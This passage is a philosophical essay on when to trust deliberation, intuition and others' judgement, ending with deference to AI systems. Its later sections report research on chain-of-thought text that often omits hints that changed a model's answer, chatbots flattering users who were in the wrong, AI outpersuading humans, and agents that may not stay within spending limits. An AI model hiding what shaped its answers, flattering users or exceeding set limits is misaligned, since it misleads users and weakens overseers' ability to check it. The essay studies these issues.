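If the brother just repeats Omar's feeling in more than about 12% of cases, the list again does better. Ruth should therefore be careful about counting her sister's opinion as a second vote for leaving, since most of what her sister knows about the job probably comes from Ruth's complaints.

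The percentages are invented, and few people could supply real ones for their own large decisions. They also show only which flat is more likely to be better, not how much better it is. At 47%, Omar might reasonably choose the flat with the shorter lease, because that choice would be easier to undo if it turned out to be wrong.

### Whether a case against reason defeats itself

The evidence against deliberation came as arguments, which may seem to undermine that evidence. In *The Last Word*, Nagel (1997) argues that anyone who argues against a type of reasoning has to offer reasons, which people then have to assess rationally. Nobody can suspend all reasoning while deciding whether to trust it.

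Nagel is mainly attacking people who say that reason only expresses our psychology or culture. His argument is powerful against them, but it doesn't count against the claim that deliberation should sometimes give way. "Reason" can mean a standard of correctness, set by what the facts support, or the process of consciously weighing considerations, which may not meet that standard. Suppose a bookkeeper checks her old accounts and finds that she makes mistakes in mental arithmetic after six in the evening. She uses arithmetic to discover this, and she doesn't reject arithmetic when she starts using a calculator in the evenings. It would be foolish for her to keep adding in her head out of loyalty to arithmetic.

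Similarly, someone can use reasons to show that a nurse's sense of alarm is more accurate than a doctor's careful analysis. The alarm then meets the standard better than the deliberation does. According to First Things' *The (Very) Last Word*, Nagel grants that reason brings no absolute certainty and gives us no beliefs beyond revision.

In his *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, Simon Blackburn sees no reason why explaining our thinking as a natural phenomenon must undermine its authority. So even if Mercier and Sperber are right about how reasoning evolved, that history is not in itself a reason to distrust it, though the mistakes people make are one, whatever the history.

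### Whether the arbiter is always deliberation

A critic can accept the distinction between the standard and the process and still say that something has to apply the standard when guides conflict. Salamon calls reasoning the "meta-tool" for working out which methods to trust where. Omar compared his guides by multiplying probabilities, which is clearly deliberation, and Alexander used reasoning to decide to ignore certain arguments. Perhaps the other guides get all their authority from deliberation, and can lose it through further deliberation.

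But people often switch guides without deliberating. A driver who is chatting to a passenger falls silent when the road turns icy, without first considering where to direct her attention. If people had to deliberate before relying on any guide, they would also have to deliberate before relying on deliberation, and Kornblith's regress would begin.

Deliberation also depends on judgements that it doesn't produce. Mercier and Sperber point out that every argument rests in the end on an intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises. Omar can check his multiplication, but at some point he just sees that 62% is more than half. If we count such intuitions as part of deliberation, as the critic may reasonably do, then deliberation can't overrule intuition as a whole, because it partly consists of intuition.

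These replies don't fully answer the objection, which remains stronger than Nagel's. Once Ruth openly asks which guide she should follow, she can answer only by considering reasons. If she lets her unease decide, she has either treated it as a reason or stopped asking. Anyone who *argues* that feeling should sometimes override deliberation is also relying on reasons.

But an answer reached by deliberation need not be final. Ruth might conclude on Wednesday that her list should outweigh her unease, and find on Sunday that the unease is as strong as ever. If that rightly leads her to reopen the question, then something other than deliberation has challenged her conclusion about how much authority deliberation should have. She will deliberate again once the question is open, so the critic is right that deliberation keeps coming back. But this doesn't refute the thesis, which is only that deliberation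 may not *always* settle when other guides can override it.

### Picking the guide one likes

In practice, someone with several guides can follow whichever one favours what he already wants. Suppose Omar has set his heart on the park flat, but the station flat is better. If he follows only his deliberation, it will wrongly favour the park flat 25% of the time. If he can pick freely among his deliberation, his feeling and a brother who judges independently, at least one of them will favour it about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.65), so he is much more likely to choose the wrong flat.

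That is a good objection to having several guides with no arrangement between them. When Omar weighed all three by their track records, he couldn't drop the ones he disliked. Someone who divides decisions by subject, or gives one feeling a veto, can also choose their arrangement before knowing which option each guide supports.

Relying on deliberation alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because people can pick convenient reasons as easily as convenient guides. Franklin recommended the method Ruth used, but Mercier and Sperber quote him on people's ability to "find or make a reason for everything one has a mind to do". People can also get around a rule by deciding that today's choice is an exception, so it helps if somebody else knows the rule. Ruth could agree with her sister now that if she moves to a new project and has six good Sundays in a row, she will take the unease to have been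 about the old project and stay.

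## When to hand a judgement to someone else

Ruth's sister can hold her to a rule that Ruth chose herself. Ruth could go further and let someone else decide, as people do when they take the dose a doctor prescribes or let a solicitor word a contract. *Deference* means adopting someone else's verdict, or letting it settle the matter, in place of one's own. It can let a person benefit from what others know, but it also exposes that person to their mistakes.

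### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of when deference is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's, and answers that an authority has to serve the people who follow it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions.

1. You would act better by the reasons you already have if you tried to follow the authority's instructions than if you didn't.
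2. On the matter in question, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for yourself.
3. The authority bases its instructions on an attempt to weigh your reasons.

Suppose a runner has torn a calf muscle and wants to race in the spring. When she decides for herself, she runs too far on days when the leg feels good and injures it again. Her physiotherapist designs a plan around her race, and she would recover sooner by following it. She doesn't mind who chooses her exercises, so he meets all three conditions. He might also be a good judge of whether she should keep racing at all, but she may reasonably want to decide that herself.

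Raz thinks a legitimate authority's instruction *preempts* some of a person's own reasons. It gives her a reason to follow it and a further reason not to act on certain considerations against it. One morning the runner's plan calls for rest, but her leg feels strong. In Raz's view, she shouldn't weigh that feeling against the plan. The physiotherapist already allowed for good mornings, so the runner would be counting the same consideration twice. She would also be relying on the judgement that repeatedly led to her injuries. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

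Preemption can be limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instructions override an employee's view about the most efficient way to work, but not the objection that a task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the plan might settle what the runner does when her leg feels strong, but not when she has a sudden pain in her chest.

*Against Deference to Authority* argues that, at least when obeying the state, people will probably get better results from an automatic habit they can break than from excluding their own reasons. The runner could rest by habit and still respond if something were plainly wrong. This would protect her from bad instructions only if she can tell a real exception from a strong wish to run.

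Raz thinks that people who defer still rely on themselves, because "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". The runner no longer puts her own judgement first in choosing her exercises, but she still uses it to decide whom to follow. Kirby points out that this argument works only if the physiotherapist's authority depends on her believing that the physiotherapist passes the test. Raz sometimes seems to require such a belief, but his account of government implies that a state can have authority over citizens who mistakenly reject it.

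For a private choice like Ruth's, the harder question is how she could know that someone passes. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's theory for requiring people to be able to know this. The runner can at least compare her results when she followed a plan with those when she didn't. Ruth has no similar record for people who might choose her career for her.

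Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reasons for authority. If you would manage your money better by obeying a neighbour who is good with investments, it doesn't follow that she has a right to give you orders. This is a serious objection to the test as an account of who may command whom. Star and Delmas's *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* starts from a thinner idea of practical authority, which is simply authority about what to do rather than what to believe. Ruth needs only something like this thinner idea, because she is asking whose verdict she would do well to follow.

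### An expert's word as evidence

Zagzebski, who argues from self-trust to trust in others, extends preemption to beliefs. She holds that if you judge you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out yourself, the expert's belief should replace your own reasons. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that an expert's word is further evidence, often very strong, to be weighed with everything else you know.

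Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time about whether a mole is harmless, her patient is right 60% of the time, and they disagree about one mole. If their mistakes are independent, the doctor is right in about 86% of their disagreements, by the same calculation Omar used for his list and his feeling. A patient who replaces his own reasons with the doctor's verdict will be 90% confident in it, while one who weighs both will be 86% confident. Both will probably do what the doctor recommends.

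The main argument for preemption is based on such track records. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever he feels strongly, he will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. He would gain only if he were more reliable than she is in the cases where he feels strongly, and feeling strongly doesn't make him so. He may know something she doesn't, such as that the mole changed shape last month, but he can often tell her. Once she has taken his evidence into account, his own opinion may add nothing to hers.

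Lackey objects that preemption leads to blind trust. Suppose a doctor who has always been reliable tells a patient to take ninety sleeping tablets before bed. If the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons, he has no way to notice the mistake. A defender of preemption can say that the doctor's authority covers only sensible doses, or that such an instruction shows something has gone wrong with her. But the patient can recognise either problem only by using his own knowledge of tablets.

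Raz suggested allowing for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, you can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. A total that is wrong by thousands may look plausible. An authority's instructions could then preempt your reasons except when you can see a mistake without reworking the whole question. The patient can reject ninety tablets on this basis, though he still shouldn't try to calculate his own dose.

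This makes preemption a sensible policy for people who would misuse their own evidence. But it implies that some of that evidence still counts, as Lackey says.

### Deferring to one's future self

Most people already leave many decisions to their future selves. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called *Reflection* for how far to trust them. If you learn that you will later give a claim a certain probability, you should give it that probability now. Suppose you are told on Monday that you will be 70% sure a house has damp after reading a surveyor's report on Friday. According to Reflection, you should be 70% sure on Monday. A logical inductor approximately follows a similar rule about its own later probabilities.

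Suppose a man knows at eight o'clock that by midnight he will have drunk six glasses of wine and be 95% sure that he can drive home safely. He shouldn't be 95% sure of it at eight. He has good reason to disagree with his later self, and to give a friend his keys. He would be breaking the rule that you should now be as confident of something as you expect to be later. Van Fraassen argued that a clever bookmaker could sell people who break this rule a series of bets, some now and some later, on which they would be certain to lose money. But the philosopher David Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker could also profit from a husband and wife who disagree, which doesn't show that either of them is irrational.

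We could limit Reflection to future selves or other people who are sober and better informed. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why it would still fail if the expert is *modest*, meaning that she isn't certain that hers are the opinions to follow. If you learn that hers are the opinions to follow, you become certain of something she still doubts, so you can't simply have adopted her opinions.

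In an example based on one of theirs, a painting is either genuine or forged, and you think each is equally likely. You know that if it is genuine, the expert opinion will be 90% in favour of "genuine", and if it is forged, 80% in favour of "forged". You learn that the expert opinion is 90% in favour of "genuine". That happens only if the painting is genuine, so you should be certain that it is, although under Reflection you should be only 90% sure. The valuer who holds this opinion can't make the same inference, because she isn't sure that hers is the expert opinion.

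Several philosophers repaired the rule so that you adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that hers were the opinions to follow. This rule, *New Reflection*, gives the right answer about the painting, because the valuer would then be certain too. But it also lets you defer to a valuer who is only 20% confident of the truth, whichever way it turns out, because he too could work out the truth if he learned that his was the opinion to follow. You may therefore defer to him even though you know that his actual opinion always favours the wrong answer.

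### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for *every* decision, that it be made using their probabilities instead of yours. They call this principle *Value* and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The expert chooses the option with the best average result according to her probabilities, but the gains and losses are still yours.

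Suppose you have to bet on whether the painting is genuine or forged, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. On your own, you expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 from either bet.

If the painting is genuine, the good valuer is 90% confident that it is. She expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from betting on "genuine" and −0.8 from betting on "forged", so she bets on "genuine" and wins. If it is forged, she is 80% confident that it is, so she expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on "forged" and wins again. The bad valuer gives the truth only a 20% probability, so he always expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the wrong bet.

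| Who decides | Result if genuine | Result if forged | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, betting on "genuine" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The good valuer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bad valuer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

You should let the good valuer decide, even though you can't satisfy Reflection towards her. The bad valuer would be just as useful if you asked for his opinion and did the opposite, but you should never let him place the bet.

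One bet isn't enough to show that you should defer on everything, and nobody could check every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent condition on opinions alone. They call it *Total Trust*. Let X be any quantity, such as the price a painting will fetch, and let t be any number. If you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t:

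E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E is your estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely you think each one is. The good valuer passes in the example because you should be 100% confident that the painting is genuine when she is at least 90% confident. The condition includes "at least" because learning that she is confident may make you more confident than she is.

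Dorst and colleagues proved that you satisfy Total Trust exactly when you satisfy Value. An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose that, on learning that a dealer estimates a box is worth £100 or more, you would estimate that it is worth only £90. Suppose also that she never gives an estimate between £99 and £100. You wouldn't let her choose for you between the box and £99. She would take the box when she thinks it is worth at least £100 and the £99 otherwise, but by your estimate you would do better to take the £99 every time. The other half of the proof shows that if there is any decision you would rather keep, Total Trust fails for some quantity.

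Sometimes you should not let an adviser decide for you even though you trust her probabilities for every yes-or-no claim. In another of their examples, put here in pounds, an investment could gain £29, lose £3 or lose £13. You give these outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 26p. If you learned that the adviser was at least 60% confident of a claim, you would be at least 60% confident of it too, and the same goes for any other percentage. But whichever outcome will occur, she expects a profit and will invest, so by leaving the decision to her you would still expect to lose 26p.

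Dorst and colleagues also proved that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours, on every reasonable way of scoring accuracy. You can expect an expert to do better than you when you don't yet know what she will say. The case of the two weather forecasters, who each expected their own forecast to score better, is different because Ana already knew that Ben's forecast was 20% and still believed 70%.

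### Deferring on some questions only

Few people deserve deference on everything. Dorst and colleagues observe that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They suggest that you defer to her about the weather if you would let her make any decision whose results depend only on the weather. They have proved that being willing to do this implies Total Trust about the weather, but they only conjecture the converse.

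You can defer in this way even if you wouldn't adopt the forecaster's exact figures. Suppose a market trader can stock umbrellas for the day. He makes £45 if it rains and loses £55 if it doesn't. Adapting an example from Dorst and colleagues, suppose there are four equally common kinds of day:

- The forecaster is certain of rain, and it rains.
- She says there is a 60% chance of rain, and it rains.
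- She says there is a 60% chance of rain, and it stays dry.
- She is certain that it will stay dry, and it does.

It rains on half of all days, so without a forecast the trader expects to lose £5 if he stocks umbrellas. He is better off stocking none and making nothing. If he lets the forecaster decide, she stocks them on the first three kinds of day, because she expects a profit of £5 when she puts the chance of rain at 60%. He then makes an average of (45 + 45 − 55 + 0) ÷ 4 = £8.75. He should let her decide, even though it rains on only half the days when she says 60%.

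But he could listen to her and then decide. If he knows her record, he will stock umbrellas only when she is certain of rain and make £45 ÷ 4 = £11.25. Value compares letting an expert decide with deciding *without hearing her opinion*. If advice is free and you use it perfectly, you can never expect to do worse, by your own probabilities, by hearing it and then deciding. So the theorem doesn't justify handing over a decision when you could take advice instead. You would need a further reason, such as lack of time or a tendency, like the runner's, to misuse advice.

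Most decisions also depend on more than one question. Ruth may be right to defer to a pension adviser about what her pension will pay if she leaves now. But whether she should leave also depends on how much she would enjoy the workshop, which he may know less about than she does.

### A delegate with other goals

The theorem assumes that the expert contributes only probabilities and uses them to pursue your goals, but real delegates have goals of their own. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. The agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer, after allowing for many differences between the houses. An agent who persuades a client to accept an early offer saves herself work and loses only a small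 part of her commission. She may know the market well and still give advice that costs the client money.

Suppose you choose the better of two flats 65% of the time, and a letting agent would choose it 80% of the time if she were trying to serve you. Sometimes she serves another goal instead, such as filling a flat that nobody wants. If that happens in 10% of cases, and you count all of them as failures, she chooses well 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so you still gain by delegating. You stop gaining when the share of those cases reaches 1 − 0.65 ÷ 0.8, or about 19%.

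If her other goal happens to favour the right flat half the time, delegation is worthwhile until that goal decides 50% of cases. If the 80% is her record with past clients, it already includes the times she served herself, and subtracting them again would count them twice. Subtracting them makes sense only if the 80% comes from a test of her skill with nothing at stake.

Raz's third condition rules out a delegate who ignores your reasons, but you may not be able to tell whether she does. You can at least ask how she is paid, and make the decision yourself if one answer would earn her more than another.

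### A formula that copies the judge

You can hand a judgement to a formula built from your own past judgements, which has no goals of its own. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 clinicians used scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that person's judgements. He did not use the correct diagnoses to build these formulas.

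The clinicians' verdicts had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. The improvement is small, but it is surprising that a simplified copy could beat the original at all. Robyn Dawes, who reviewed this work in 1979, described a larger difference in a study where students predicted other students' grades. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 when the students made them and 0.50 when their formulas did.

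The usual explanation is that people apply their own policies inconsistently. A clinician may judge the same scores differently when she is tired or has just seen a striking case. The formula keeps her general approach and removes these variations, which helps only if they are mostly errors. If they reflect something useful that she noticed and the formula left out, it will do worse than she does.

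Dawes found that the exact weights people gave each score mattered surprisingly little. In Goldberg's data, formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies, with a correlation of 0.30, as long as each score counted in the right direction. Giving every score the same weight raised the correlation to 0.34. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. This gives some support to Ruth's decision to write her considerations down, though her list covers one decision and is not a formula tested on hundreds.

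A formula also can't account for facts it doesn't include. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined one that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction. But, as with Raz's clear mistakes, people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. A formula copied from a prejudiced interviewer will apply his prejudice to every applicant.

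### Deferring on moral questions

People who happily defer to a doctor about a mole often feel uneasy about someone who takes all her moral views from a friend. Alison Hills argues that adults normally have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions. Someone who only accepts a verdict may not understand why it is right, and Hills thinks such understanding is important to being a good person. David Enoch replies that if someone else is more likely to know whether an action would wrong a third person, refusing to defer puts the third person at greater risk, and that it would be reckless to do this just to keep one's independence.

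In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen looks for a middle position on moral deference. He suggests that people should by default think for themselves about morality, but that other reasons can override this. He points out that if you tell him how far arctic foxes range, he can go on believing you for twenty years without checking. But if he believes that hunting them to extinction is wrong purely because you said so, something already seems amiss, and it seems worse if he still has no other reason after twenty years.

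Suppose a dying patient's family asks a new nurse at three in the morning not to tell him his diagnosis. She has to answer now, and an experienced colleague tells her it would be wrong to deceive him if he asks. She can reasonably follow that advice tonight, but she should think about it later. On Knutzen's view, this is because people expect a mature person to make her moral views her own, as parents hope their children will, and not because her belief loses its justification by morning. He allows exceptions, for example when someone has more important things to do than reflect.

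The nurse also has a practical reason to understand the advice. If another family asks her to delay bad news until the patient's daughter arrives, she can't tell whether the same answer applies unless she knows why deception was wrong in the first case. If she can always ask her colleague, this reason is weaker, and the argument depends more on Hills's ideal of understanding.

Enoch's argument also requires her to identify someone with better moral judgement. She can check a doctor's record against what happened to the patients, but she has to use her own moral judgement to check a colleague's moral record. Huck took his views about slavery from the respectable people around him, who seemed the obvious authorities. He might have done better to defer to an abolitionist, but he would first have needed some reason to think the abolitionist was right.

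## Handing judgement to AI systems

Anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot a moral or practical question and get a fluent answer in seconds, whereas Huck would have had to cross a river to find an abolitionist. Ruth could hand four different things to an AI system.

- **A prediction:** she asks how likely a small piano workshop is to survive for five years, and uses the answer in her own list.
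- **Advice:** she describes her situation and asks what she should do, but makes the decision herself.
- **A choice with set goals:** she says that she wants craft work near home for at least £25,000 a year, and lets the system apply for jobs and accept an offer.
- **The setting of goals:** she asks how much security ought to matter to her compared with craft, and adopts the answer.

Predictions are the easiest for her to check, because in five years the workshop will be open or closed. Goals are the hardest, because she would judge the results by the goals she had just adopted.

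### Predictions

People defer to weather forecasters because forecasters have long track records, and some AI systems now have track records too. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when these systems deserve deference. He counts a source as an *epistemic authority* for someone if it is much better placed than they are to find the truth in some field, it can help them find it, and they rightly recognise this. Lange argues that a source doesn't need beliefs or intentions to be an authority. Software that finds tumours on scans more accurately than a doctor could therefore be an authority for her.

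The track-record argument for preemption applies to such software as well as to human experts. Software also doesn't get tired, and it can improve faster than a person. But Lange thinks AI strengthens three familiar objections to preemption.

One objection is that no authority considers everything. The doctor may know from the patient's notes that a shadow on the scan is an old scar. She might ask a human colleague whether he had read the notes, but she may assume that software with an excellent record has already accounted for whatever she knows. Another objection is that people who trust a bad authority may have no way to notice that it is bad. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, which can also select what people read and doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt. The point about hesitation and self-doubt fits scanning software better than chatbots, which do contradict themselves. The last objection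 is that a doctor who drops her own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict has no reasons left, so she can't learn from the case or explain it to the patient.

Lange concludes that a system's output should be one reason among others, though usually a weighty one. Users should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

1. The question is outside the field in which people have tested the system.
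2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user knows something that the system plausibly didn't take into account.

In practice this is close to preemption with exceptions, because a user simply defers unless one of these situations applies. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, although carefully tested software for medical images comes close. A chatbot's verdict on Ruth's job doesn't meet it, since nobody has checked such verdicts against how people's lives turned out.

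### Knowing when to overrule

Lange's users have to recognise the exceptions. Suppose a doctor and some software each classify 1,000 moles as harmless or dangerous. The software is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 260 moles, with the software right on about 180 and the doctor on about 80. Their combined accuracy depends on how the doctor settles these disagreements.

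| Who decides when they disagree | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The doctor, every time | 800 |
| The software, every time | 900 |
| The doctor, in half the cases at random | 850 |
| The doctor, in 60 cases where she is right and 30 where she is wrong | 930 |

She improves on the software only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

People often can't tell when to rely on an AI system and when to overrule it. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Combinations did better when people alone outperformed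 the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. Perhaps people who know a subject well also know better when to overrule a machine.

Most of those experiments came before people used chatbots widely. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how people use chatbots to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who used it also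 became more confident, even when they accepted its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done didn't eliminate it.

The name makes the behaviour sound worse than it may be. On these figures, people with access to the assistant would do better overall as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40), and a good chatbot is right about such puzzles far more often than that. Their mistake was to check too little when checking was as easy as adding five cents to $1.05.

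### Confidence and visible reasoning

Users could better judge when to defer to a system if its confidence matched its accuracy. A system is *well calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training, but much less so after the further training that made it a helpful assistant. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers. Longer explanations made users more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Users overestimated accuracy less when the explanations were rewritten to reflect the model's internal confidence.

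Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare AI systems with older machines that give warnings. A radiographer can see when a patient breathes during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on. Most AI systems give no such warnings, and small changes to an input can produce wildly wrong answers with high stated confidence. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case is unlike those in the system's training data, though they admit that evidence for this is still lacking.

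Many chatbots now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, but this may not warn users when an answer is unreliable. This *chain of thought* is text that a model generates before its final answer. It often makes the answer more accurate, but it may not show how the model reached it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Similarly, shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings didn't mention the stockings' position when explaining their choice. Newer models may do better, but users can't tell from the text alone whether it leaves out something that affected the answer.

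Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that visible reasoning also encourages people to defer. On their account, the text resembles human thought, so people come to see the system as something that could make a judgement for them, and they defer if they also believe it knows more than they do. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it draws on research on other kinds of explanation. In medical studies, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, explanations led lay people to accept wrong answers more often, while experienced doctors were better at resisting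 them.

Lack and colleagues want companies to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They compare AI systems with drugs, which doctors can prescribe based on good trials without knowing exactly how they work. This is sensible advice for a patient who can't assess the reasons, but it goes too far for a user who can, because a valid proof is valid however the model came to write it. If a chatbot tells Ruth that leaving before 55 would reduce her pension, and cites the rule, she can look it up.

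Another solution is to have the person and the machine judge separately, instead of asking the person to correct the machine. Buijsman and colleagues describe a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the images separately, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the patient had further tests. This detected more cancers and saved time, and the radiologist kept practising her own judgement because she never saw the system's answer first. The arrangement suits screening because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but it would suit a decision between two jobs less well.

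### Advice

An AI system that can answer a question correctly on its own may still fail to help the person who asks it. In a randomised trial described by the Oxford Internet Institute, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. They reported that the language models alone could name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't recognise the right suggestion when it appeared. The models are now old, but even a better model depends on what the user tells it.

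People do act on advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in how much the researchers' instructions stressed safety, how practical the advice was, and whether the model had personal information about the participant.

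Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones, and even 62% of those with the most severe problems followed it. Ruth might be a little more cautious, since people followed career advice (65%) less often than health advice (73%).

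The advice didn't make people measurably happier than talking about hobbies. The well-being of those given advice dipped just after the conversation, and by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, since three weeks is too short to judge a change of career. Both groups had also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have done without one. The reported rates of following advice are probably too high, since nearly 60% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice too. But by Raz's test, people need some reason to think they will do better by following an adviser, and this trial didn't provide one.

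Other trials have found small or short-lived benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier after five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an app designed to improve well-being benefited students. But in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an early improvement in mood faded with use, and a month of conversations with an AI system that sought a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

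### Flattery and persuasion

People may like advice that serves them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51% of them that they were not.

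Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the result.

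These experiments had no group that received no reply, so we can't tell how much of the difference between groups came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. But participants thought the flattering replies were better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People's satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good. Developers who train models to get high ratings from users may be training them to flatter.

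Distrusting AI only partly protects people from bad advice. Early results from Utrecht University's pilot study *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* suggest that people trust the same advice less when they think it comes from AI. That could lead them to reject bad advice about their marriages, but also good advice about computer security.

Ruth also can't rely on how convincing the advice sounds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Scott Alexander's warning about skilled writers applies here too. Ruth can test the system by asking, in separate conversations, for the best case for staying and the best case for leaving. If both convince her, she should ignore the eloquence and look for facts she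 can check.

### Choices with set goals

Suppose a man tells an AI system to book him the cheapest train that reaches Leeds before noon. It books a non-refundable ticket that gives him four minutes to change platforms, which isn't enough because he walks with a stick. The system predicted the arrival time accurately and did what he asked, but he hadn't mentioned everything he cared about. Dorst and colleagues' theorem doesn't justify leaving such a choice to the system, because a short instruction rarely includes all of a person's goals.

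He could reduce the risk by setting limits, such as a maximum price and no purchase without his approval, but these only help if the system stays within them. A system can be very good at reaching a goal and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised, so a high score on difficult tasks isn't evidence that it will stay within a spending limit. It makes sense to start with decisions that are easy to reverse, and to enforce the important limits from outside the system. For example, giving it a bank card with only £100 on it would cap his losses at £100 even if the software ignored his instructions.

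Setting limits in advance is harder for personal choices, because people may not know what matters to them until they see the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and tell them how many hours to wait before sending, and they seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying such things as "it wasn't me". They had chosen the goal, perhaps a second date, but they had also wanted the other person to like *them*.

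### The setting of goals

In the same study, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who let Claude decide what was right or what they should value. They had another AI model grade each conversation from "none" to "severe". Occasionally asking for an opinion on values counts as mild, while writing "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe.

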